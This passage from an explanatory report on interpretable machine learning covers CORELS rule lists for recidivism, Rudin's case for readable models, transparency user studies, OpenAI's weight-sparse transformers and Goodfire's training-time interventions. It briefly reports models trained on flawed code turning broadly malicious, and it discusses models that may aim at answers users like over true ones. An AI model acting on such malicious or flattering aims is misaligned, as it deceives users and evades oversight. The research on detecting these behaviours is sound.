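CORELS left race out of the rules even when it was available as an input, but its lists, like COMPAS, still wrongly predicted a new charge more often for black defendants than for white ones. This may be because the rules use age and past crimes. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The researchers say people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the model, but they don't claim that their lists are fair. They also warn against basing policy on the lists, which don't identify the causes of crime or weigh the harm of wrongly predicting a new charge against the harm of failing to predict one.

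### How the algorithm proves that a list is best

CORELS gives each list $d$ a score and looks for the lowest one:

$$R(d) = \frac{\text{number of training cases } d \text{ gets wrong}}{N} + \lambda K$$

Here $N$ is the number of training cases, $K$ is the number of rules before the default, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each rule. For the Broward County lists, $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct the predictions for at least half a percent of the training cases, or about 31 of some 6,200 people, to be included.

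The algorithm had about 122 conditions to build rules from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are 25 billion possible lists of up to five rules, and checking them all would take about nine hours on a laptop. Checking every list of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

CORELS avoids most of this work because the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction, so later rules can't correct a mistake. The mistakes among people already covered, plus the penalty for the rules so far, set a minimum score for every longer list that starts the same way. Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and gets 33.5% of cases wrong, for a score of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 34.5% of all cases, no list that starts with them can score below 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, so the algorithm discards all the longer lists without examining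 them.

Another shortcut uses defendants with identical recorded characteristics, for whom a list must make the same prediction. If six out of ten such defendants face new charges, any list will be wrong about at least four. CORELS adds these unavoidable mistakes to the minimum. When the researchers switched this step off, the program ran for more than two hours and reached its memory limit without finishing. With all the shortcuts on, it examined 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds on a laptop. It typically found the best list within about a second and spent the remaining time proving that no other list was better.

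The proof covers only lists made from those conditions, with that penalty, on the training data. Different age brackets might give a better list. But the proof does help builders diagnose poor results. Older methods add one rule at a time and may miss the best combination, so when they give poor results, builders can't tell whether the search failed or no short list would have worked. With CORELS, builders can rule out a failed search.

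### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, helped develop CORELS. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, builders should use a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one afterwards.

Rudin points out that an explanation of this kind is usually a second model that imitates the first. If it matched the first model perfectly, nobody would need the first model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. Even a close imitation may produce the same outputs for different reasons. ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend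 on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Her argument works well against imitations, but it doesn't rule out an incomplete explanation that is correct in what it includes, such as the two facts that were enough to guarantee a mortgage refusal in the earlier example.

Rudin's practical arguments are about what happens in court. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Short public formulas can still be miscalculated, though. Angelino and colleagues mention a lawsuit over miscalculations of a published score with only nine factors. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. With a readable model, they could see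 this at once.

COMPAS is opaque mainly because its formula is secret, which makes it an awkward example for Rudin's general argument. Experts designed it, and she thinks its formula would count as interpretable if the company published it. The comparison with CORELS is good evidence that the secret formula and the long questionnaire added no accuracy. It is much weaker evidence on whether short rules can replace a neural network that its own builders can't understand.

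Rudin has other evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but interpretable models did just as well and one won a prize.

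The results from CORELS are broadly similar. On the Broward County data, Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS, COMPAS and eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees. The methods did differ in predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they frisked. Three less readable methods correctly predicted more of the weapons found than CORELS did, but also raised more false alarms. Which method is better depends on how one weighs a missed weapon against a needless search.

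Rudin proposes that nobody be allowed to deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), the deployer would have to prove that no such model exists, and opaque models would then rarely or never be used for these decisions. Such a proof would be extremely hard to give. CORELS can prove that no better rule list can be built from a fixed set of conditions, but nobody can search every kind of model that a person might find readable. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies be required to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task, is much easier to comply with.

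### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's explanation for these results concerns the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $L^*$ is the lowest error anyone has achieved, and $\varepsilon$ is the loss of accuracy one is willing to accept, the set is

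$$\{\, f : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Limited data often isn't enough to determine which of many different models is right, so the set of sufficiently accurate models may be large. If those models also make varied predictions, Rudin argues, some of them can probably be approximated well by simpler functions, and some of those functions will be accurate enough to belong to the set too, though she doesn't claim that the world itself is simple.

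For Rudin's argument to hold, the set must be large and its members must make different predictions, since a thousand networks that make the same predictions are no sign that a simple rule would do. People must also be able to read the simpler functions, which is why her strongest claims are about tables of data whose columns already have a meaning. Even then, the argument shows only that a simple model probably exists, and it may be hard to find. Rudin takes the set to be large when very different algorithms perform about equally well, as they did on the Broward County data. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't measure the set or show that it contains a readable model. CORELS does show this for the Broward County problem, by finding a readable model.

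One drawback of a large Rashomon set is that a defendant's prediction can depend on which tenth of the data the researchers left out. In the three runs that didn't produce the list above, CORELS added a rule that predicts yes for anyone aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences, so a man of 23 with two prior offences gets a no from the list above and a yes from the other. The builders can identify the rule that produced either answer, but they have little reason to prefer one list to the other. The reason the defendant is given is therefore faithful to the model but partly an accident of sampling. Rudin thinks that a choice of good models can be an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

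### Do people use a clear model well?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on how readable models affect their users. A total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed a weighted sum. The model had either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights and prediction or only the prediction. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments, so the researchers could attribute differences in participants' behaviour to the way they presented the model.

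In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Seeing the model's weights improved their guesses only when the model was small. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed best, while those who could see all eight weights of the larger model guessed worse than people who saw no weights.

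People who saw the two-input model's weights followed its advice no more closely than people given the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following the advice more closely would have helped, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The experiment also included apartments that the model was certain to misprice. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices closer to the national median, gave the same result.

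In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but there was no significant difference with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment. They also suggest that people who saw no weights started with a lower price in mind because they wrongly assumed the model would account for the odd layout. That can't fully explain the gap, which remained in the fourth experiment even though the guessing step was left out.

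These results count against Rudin's hope that judges would notice what a readable model leaves out. Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model could tell that it ignored bedrooms, yet they were worse at correcting for this than participants who didn't see the weights. But the experiments tested only laypeople, on one type of model and one task, so judges with three short rules might do better.

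The evidence is more favourable for builders. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its weights, including how much it added to the price for a bathroom. They say such cases would have been harder to find with an opaque model. A readable model can help people find its faults, even though it can distract people who use it to price apartments.

### Feeling able to predict a system

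People may also feel that they can predict a system when they can't. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure this feeling. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with six statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". People may feel unsure because they haven't seen enough of the system's behaviour or because they believe it is partly random, and the statements cover both reasons.

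To compare the feeling with actual ability, the researchers showed 200 people 20 short restaurant reviews and whether a program had rated each one positive or negative. The participants then predicted its ratings of new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. The program added up scores for individual words, so its builders could read all of it. It also made systematic mistakes. It rated "I do not like it!" as negative but "Wasn't good..." as positive, because it handled contractions badly.

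The correlation between how predictable the program felt and how many verdicts people predicted correctly was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people made worse predictions but didn't feel less able to predict. Highlighting the important words in colour made the program feel more predictable than showing the same information in a bar chart, but didn't improve people's predictions.

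In a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, people who found the program more predictable were moderately better at predicting it. People who trusted it more did worse. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook that for knowledge of the program. In an earlier test with coloured shapes and arbitrary labels, where people had no opinions of their own, their ratings of predictability did vary with how predictable the system was.

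Only 25 people saw each of the two noisy versions, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The participants were also users. Builders know more about their systems, but they too could mistake familiarity for an ability to predict. They can check by writing down the outputs they expect before running the system, then counting how many they got right. Anyone who carefully applies the Broward County rules will predict every output correctly, but those outputs will still be wrong about re-arrest for about a third of the defendants.

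### When the inputs mean nothing to people

People can understand a short rule only if they understand its inputs. "More than three prior offences" describes something a judge can look up and dispute. "If pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.6, predict cat" is just as short, but it explains nothing, and if the camera moves slightly, the same pixel will show something else. A word fragment such as "un" is a little better, but it appears in too many words to be very informative. Angelino and colleagues therefore say that CORELS isn't meant for raw images or other data whose features people can't interpret. Even with meaningful inputs, CORELS may have difficulty proving that a list is the best one if many of them are strongly correlated.

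They suggest that another program first turn the image into meaningful features, which CORELS then combines into rules. Concept bottlenecks follow a similar plan. The rules would be as clear as before, but their reliability would depend on whatever produced the features. If a network wrongly detects a fracture in an X-ray, a doctor can apply the rules correctly and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

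Rudin also describes networks, built by her colleagues, that classify images by comparing parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks the team derived them from. The comparisons are part of the computation, so the explanation they give is faithful but incomplete. The network also learns what counts as similar, and a viewer who sees two matching heads may not know whether the match depends on the beak's shape, the feathers' colour or the light in the photograph.

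## OpenAI's sparse transformer: a language model with most connections removed

The builders of the bird classifier let training determine what counted as a match. Training determines far more in a language model, since nobody specifies which concepts the model should use between reading a text and predicting the next token. In November 2025, six researchers at OpenAI published a set of small language models designed to make the computation between those two steps easier to read. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, without giving the models a list of concepts, then checked whether the parts that remained had meanings people could state.

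Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They are a different group from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who wrote the survey of built-in designs. A circuit is a small set of connected network parts that carries out one identifiable task.

### Why a neuron rarely means one thing

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron (a unit that computes one weighted sum) connects to every unit in the previous layer. Researchers usually find that a mix of unrelated inputs activates such a neuron. One proposed cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, the network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several units, and each unit takes part in several patterns.

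Two units are enough to store three concepts this way. For example, the pattern for quotation marks could be (1, 0), for brackets (−0.5, 0.87) and for loops (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a concept, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the concept's pattern, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. If only a quotation mark is present, the reading for quotation marks is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. If a quotation mark and a bracket occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts read as about 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well as long as the concepts seldom occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the first unit sees it rise for quotation marks and fall for both brackets and loops, and can't give it a sensible name.

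In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) measured how far this mixing can go. They built a small language model in which each neuron had a fairly specific function, then trained narrower, dense layers to imitate its layers. Each dense neuron blended about 150 of the specialised ones.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages superposition. In the example, a neuron that detects brackets needs a weight from both units, but it would need only one weight if brackets had their own unit. When training can keep very few weights, sharing units uses too many of them. The network then needs more units, but the builders can add those without adding nonzero weights.

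### Training under a shrinking limit

The OpenAI models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, one per residual channel. Each layer reads from some channels and adds its results to others. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of neurons that work on one token at a time, while attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

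The training text was 35 billion tokens of Python code that the team had generated with versions of GPT-4, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code. Training began with a dense network, and each step went as follows:

1. The training program computed the loss and adjusted every weight, including those that stood at zero.
2. In each weight matrix (the table of weights between two sets of units), it kept the entries furthest from zero and set all the others to zero.
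3. It kept a slightly smaller share than in the step before. The share usually fell over the first half of training and then stayed at its target.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.90, −0.02, 0 and 0, and at most two can be nonzero. If the next adjustment changes them to 0.90, −0.02, 0.03 and 0.01, the program keeps 0.90 and 0.03 and sets the other two to zero. A weight at zero can therefore become nonzero again, but only by replacing another.

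In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero. According to OpenAI, each neuron had a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in a dense network.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. This table adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the latest token. It is large, but its meaning is obvious, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

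The team understood the training recipe less well than the table. They found a bug that tightened the limit too abruptly for some weights, but fixing it seemed to make the models very slightly worse, so they left the bug in.

### Cutting a model down to one task

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing Python code. In one, it must follow a variable's name with either `.add` or `+=`, and the right choice depends on whether the variable is a set or a string. In another, the right choice between `in` and a colon depends on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`.

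For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the job. It gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is very small: a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention layer, or the point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. If $k$ is the number of nodes still switched on and $c$ is a price per node, the program minimised

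$$\text{task loss} + c\,k$$

The team switched off a node by fixing it at its average activation over the training data, rather than at zero. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

On average across the tasks, the circuits from a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with about the same overall loss on Python code. Gao and colleagues then tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the tasks, and they passed both tests. A circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task when everything outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. It is necessary if the model fails when only the circuit is fixed this way and the rest runs normally. A circuit could pass the first test and fail the second if the model had a spare mechanism for the same task.

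A person may not be able to follow even a small circuit, so the researchers worked through three by hand. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about one researcher-day on each.

### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string must close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and the researchers could draw all of it.

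An early MLP layer contains two neurons that react to an opening quote. The first is positive for both single and double quotes, so it marks where the quote is. The second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type. Much later in the network, an attention head (one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer) copies the quote type to the end of the string.

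Attention involves three quantities: a query $q$ from the current token, and a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ from each token $i$ up to that point. The head adds up the values, giving each token a share of

$$\frac{e^{q k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}}$$

In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that marks the quote and the value from the neuron that records its type. Suppose $qk$ is 5 for the opening quote and 0 for two other tokens. The quote gets about 0.99 of the attention. If a double quote has a value of +1 and the other tokens have values of 0, the head's output is +0.99, which raises the probability of a closing double quote. For a single quote, with a value of −1, the output is −0.99. With 50 other tokens, the quote's share would fall to 0.75, but the output would keep its sign, so the model would still predict the correct closing quote.

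The researchers believed the query was a constant, so they tested fixing it at one value across all the training data. The loss per token rose by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. They also looked at what the nodes did outside the task. One node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, even in ordinary code. They acknowledge that they picked this example because it was so clean and that other nodes were less clean.

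The main components of the quote circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This made the team optimistic that someone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Counting brackets, and predicting a mistake

The second task was to close a list. A flat list such as `[4, 7, 2` needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as `[[4, 7, 2` needs two. The simplified circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It works in three stages:

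1. The channels for each token record whether it is an opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives every token the same share, so its output is the average of these records over the whole text so far. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the model closes two brackets instead of one.

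Gao and colleagues realised that the model could miscount opening brackets because it averages them over the length of the text. Suppose it closes two brackets when the average is above 0.07 and one when it is below. In a 20-token text, a flat list has one opening bracket, so the average is 1/20 = 0.05 and the model correctly closes one. A nested list has two, so the average is 2/20 = 0.10 and the model correctly closes two. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 2/40 = 0.05 and the model should wrongly close only one. The opposite mistake should also be possible. If a comment before a flat list contains a stray opening bracket and the text is 25 tokens long, the average is 2/25 = 0.08 and the model should wrongly close two.

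Both mistakes occurred in the real model. The first appeared in the complete model, before any pruning, and its size tracked the strength of the channel that carries the average. By reading the circuit, the researchers had predicted a failure on inputs unlike those they had studied. Readers of the apartment-price model similarly found apartments it was bound to misprice, but they had only two weights to inspect.

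Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also have been averaging, but the shared mistake is only weak evidence of that, since a dense model could lose track of a long list for other reasons. Researchers still learned from the sparse model where to look for a fault in dense models they couldn't interpret.

The diagram of the bracket circuit is simplified. The team removed some redundant parts by hand and strengthened two nodes to compensate. They say this step can hide superposition if researchers use it carelessly. In one case they checked that a later layer was merely amplifying an earlier one. The six channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could have traced this circuit without starting from the task.

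OpenAI's researchers were less sure of the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. They believe one attention head attaches the variable's name to the place where the program defined it, and another head later uses the name to find that place and copy the type. They describe this as a partial explanation that still helps to predict behaviour.

### What readability costs

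With the total number of weights held constant, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its general loss and also shrank its circuits. The wider model had more possible places for those connections and fewer connections per neuron. Training on more text also lowered the general loss, but it usually made the circuits larger.

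The improvement with width has so far held only at small scales. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still lists this as a problem. Even below that size, the circuits for more complex tasks had concepts spread over several nodes that also did other things.

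Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. An appendix explains why better programming can't close this gap completely. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, but sparse weights are scattered in no regular pattern. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, compared with about 60 trillion on its more flexible circuits. A chip made for sparse models would need extra wiring to carry any weight to any place, which would leave room for fewer calculations. The training program also has to keep track of all the weights that are at zero. A concept bottleneck requires people to name concepts, whereas here almost all of the extra requirement is computing power.

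The researchers built the sparse transformer more for study than as a useful product, and they conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Gao, writing as leogao (2025), gives the main aim as a fully interpreted model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He hopes it would help to develop a general theory of cognition. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach", but considers it acceptable because the resulting circuits are so clean.

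### Do the circuits describe the model?

The most thorough outside check is Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, he trained two-layer sparse models on children's stories and pruned them for three tasks in English. The main result mostly held up. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the tasks, but only two did on the third, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable.

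But Drori found that the pruning program could produce circuits that misrepresent the model. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori replaced the correct answers with nonsense, using "is" for men's names and "when" for women's. The program still found a circuit that gave the nonsense answers more than 95% of the time, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

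A commenter on the post suggested how this can happen. Suppose three parts of a model add +4, −4 and +1 to the score for "is". The total in the complete model is +1. If the program removes the second part, the total becomes +5, and the model may predict "is". The program's choice of which parts to remove can therefore produce behaviour that the complete model never shows.

Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was positive for men's names in the original model but negative for women's names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only in the pruned model.

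Drori's last test is the most relevant to prediction. He used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. A model could choose the pronoun correctly by matching the gender of the first name, or it could follow a wrong rule and choose the opposite gender to the second name. All the sentences used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so both rules gave the right answer. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, and Drori infers that it was using the correct rule. He ran the pruning program 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that were accurate enough, but many of them followed only the wrong rule. Anyone who relied on such a circuit would have predicted the wrong pronoun for every sentence about two men or two women.

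Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method and says his results have little bearing on whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. He also switched nodes off by setting them to zero. He suspects that setting them to their average activations, as OpenAI did, might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits don't pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace any node they call irrelevant with its activation on other, randomly chosen inputs, and swap any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't suffer.

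Drori's objection applies less to the prediction about long lists, because that prediction came true in the complete model. Its success is therefore better evidence for the bracket circuit than the circuit's small size or its accuracy on the original task.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the pruning problem by studying individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), they asked whether a short description could specify when a single weight matters, across all the kinds of text a model was trained on.

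Their program sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change most. A language model then reads those passages and proposes short rules, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule $f$, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight present only where the rule applies, then

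$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410, and restoring it only at `import` and `from` brings the loss down to 2.3401. The recovery is 0.9. The program also restores the weight everywhere *except* at those words. If that brings the loss down only to 2.3409, the recovery is 0.1. To pass, a rule must have a first recovery of at least 0.75 and a second of at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that covered every token would pass for any weight.

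In the strictest version, a rule had to keep working on ten samples of text that the language model hadn't seen. By this measure, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a good description, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. With a single sample of new text, the rates were 35% and 17% for the sparse models and 9% and 5% for the dense ones. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had higher rates than the dense ones.

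The descriptions can be more precise than a neuron's label. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model reacts to numbers, and the program found separate rules for its nine incoming weights, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most weights in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true but overstates the achievement. Out of 1,000 weights in a model that is 99% sparse, 990 are zero, and the strict test explains one or two of the other ten. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. They can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that tracked whether a passage was about a person would count as unexplained. The researchers therefore regard their rates as a lower bound.

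### Bridges and cheaper alternatives

Because sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model and connected the two with "bridges", small networks that translate one model's activations into the other's. Each attention or MLP layer has a pair of bridges before it, one for each direction. Training optimizes for accurate translation and for hybrid runs that give nearly the same predictions as the dense model alone. In a hybrid run, one model computes the first few layers, a bridge translates the activations, and the other model computes the remaining layers.

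A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one experiment, the team changed the sparse model's node that records the type of quote while the dense model was reading a double-quoted string. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second experiment, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The team calls these results preliminary, and both experiments involved four-layer models and simple choices.

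Other researchers have tried to get sparse parts from a finished model instead of training a sparse one. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W \approx AB$. They report small circuits with far less compute, and they applied the method to one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in a small model from 2019, and had to tune the result afterwards. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that the ordinary neurons of dense models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as the features from sparse autoencoders. If results like these hold for larger models, researchers will have less reason to train sparse models.

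Several other designs encourage specialised parts without telling the model what each part should mean. Korznikov and colleagues leave the weights dense but let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active for any token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 87% accuracy when that neuron would be active, compared with 61% for neurons in an equally capable dense model. About 12 neurons were typically enough to reproduce one prediction. Their sparse model has only five layers, however, and learned from simple children's stories. Codebook designs replace a layer's activations with a few entries from a learned list, so that researchers can study each entry separately. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, called experts. Engineers adopted them mainly to save computing power, and Korznikov and colleagues note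 that the units inside each expert still respond to unrelated things.

### Could researchers read a goal this way?

When Gao posted his summary, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to larger circuits. He assumed that the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

Pruning is also hard to apply to a model's goals, because it needs a task with a clearly correct answer and goals rarely provide one. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model aims to give true answers or answers that its users will like. On most questions the two aims lead to the same answer, just as the two pronoun rules did for sentences about a man and a woman. Pruning on such questions could return a circuit for either aim, regardless of which one the model has. To tell the aims apart, the researchers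 would need to include questions on which users prefer a false answer, and they would only know to do that if they already suspected these two aims.

Deep Blue's builders knew where its goal was because they had put it there. Forcing weights to zero makes a model's connections easier to trace, but it doesn't ensure that a goal is located in one place. A goal could result from hundreds of small circuits acting together, with no node that represents it, even if each circuit is as easy to understand as the bracket counter.

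Gao and colleagues accept that complex behaviour in more capable models would produce extremely large circuits. They think people may need automated tools to read them, and that some behaviour may have no simple description. They propose, more modestly, to use bridges to study a capable dense model on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception, refusal or goal-seeking. This would take much less work than explaining everything the model does. Researchers who thought they had found a circuit for a goal could test it as the OpenAI team tested the bracket counter. They would use the circuit to predict a new situation in which the complete model should behave unexpectedly, then check whether it does.

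## Goodfire's intentional design: choosing what a network learns

OpenAI made language models easier to trace by removing most of their connections, but this required a lot of extra computing power. Goodfire wants to keep the ordinary dense network and control what it learns from each training example. Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, proposes in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) that builders read what an example would teach a network and let it learn only the parts they want.

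### Correcting course during training

Companies usually train a model, test it, adjust the data or the rewards, and train again. If a chatbot uses too many emojis, its builders change the data and hope the next version uses fewer. McGrath calls this open-loop control because, as with a toaster on a timer, nothing corrects the process while it runs. A thermostat is closed-loop, since it measures the temperature and adjusts the heating. Olah's deliberate design would have builders apply what they learn from one model to the next, whereas Goodfire wants them to apply what they learn during a training run to that same run.

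Early correction would be useful because models often learn more from their training data than their builders intended. In one well-known case, researchers trained models on flawed code or bad medical advice, and the models became malicious in general. The case came up in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

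People can't inspect every update to a network's weights, so Goodfire would have a language model do it, following written instructions. A trainer could then write "stop talking like a pirate", which identifies a fault much more precisely than a low score for the whole answer. McGrath expects most of the method's near-term benefit to come late in training, when the network has already formed most of the concepts that the tools need to label.

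### Arithmetic in pirate speech

That instruction comes from Goodfire's main example, a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A network trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, the company uses the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, meaning the pattern of activations that represents it. The score for feature $i$ is

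$$s_i=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_i(t)\,(d_i\cdot g_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $a_i(t)$ is how active the feature is at token $t$. If $g_t$ is the direction to move the activations at token $t$ to lower the loss, a positive score means the example pushes the network to strengthen the feature.

Suppose the text has only two tokens, "7" and "matey". At "7", the arithmetic feature has an activation of 2 and $d_i\cdot g_t$ is 0.3, so their product is 0.6. At "matey", the pirate feature has an activation of 3 and $d_i\cdot g_t$ is 0.4, so their product is 1.2. If each feature is inactive at the other token, the averages are 0.3 for arithmetic and 0.6 for pirate speech, so the text pushes the model twice as hard towards pirate speech as towards arithmetic. In Goodfire's real breakdown, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language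 and for phrases beginning with "So", which have little to do with arithmetic.

McGrath calls this method "somewhat hacky". One weakness is that the formula gives an inactive feature a score of zero, even if the update is about to activate it. The scores also describe activations rather than the weights that training changes, and Goodfire says researchers need better tools for reading weights. A feature's meaning may also drift during training, making its label out of date.

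Even so, examining what a model learned can correct a false impression. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked a fixed set of features through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The features that grew along with the reward mostly marked paragraph breaks, new lines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature correlated with the reward at 0.93. The researchers concluded that short training runs mainly made the model's answers easier to extract. Builders who saw only the rising scores could have mistaken this change for better mathematical reasoning.

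### Why deleting the pirate direction fails

Once builders have found the pirate direction, they could try subtracting it from the update. If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the subtraction is

$$g' = g-(g\cdot d)\,d$$

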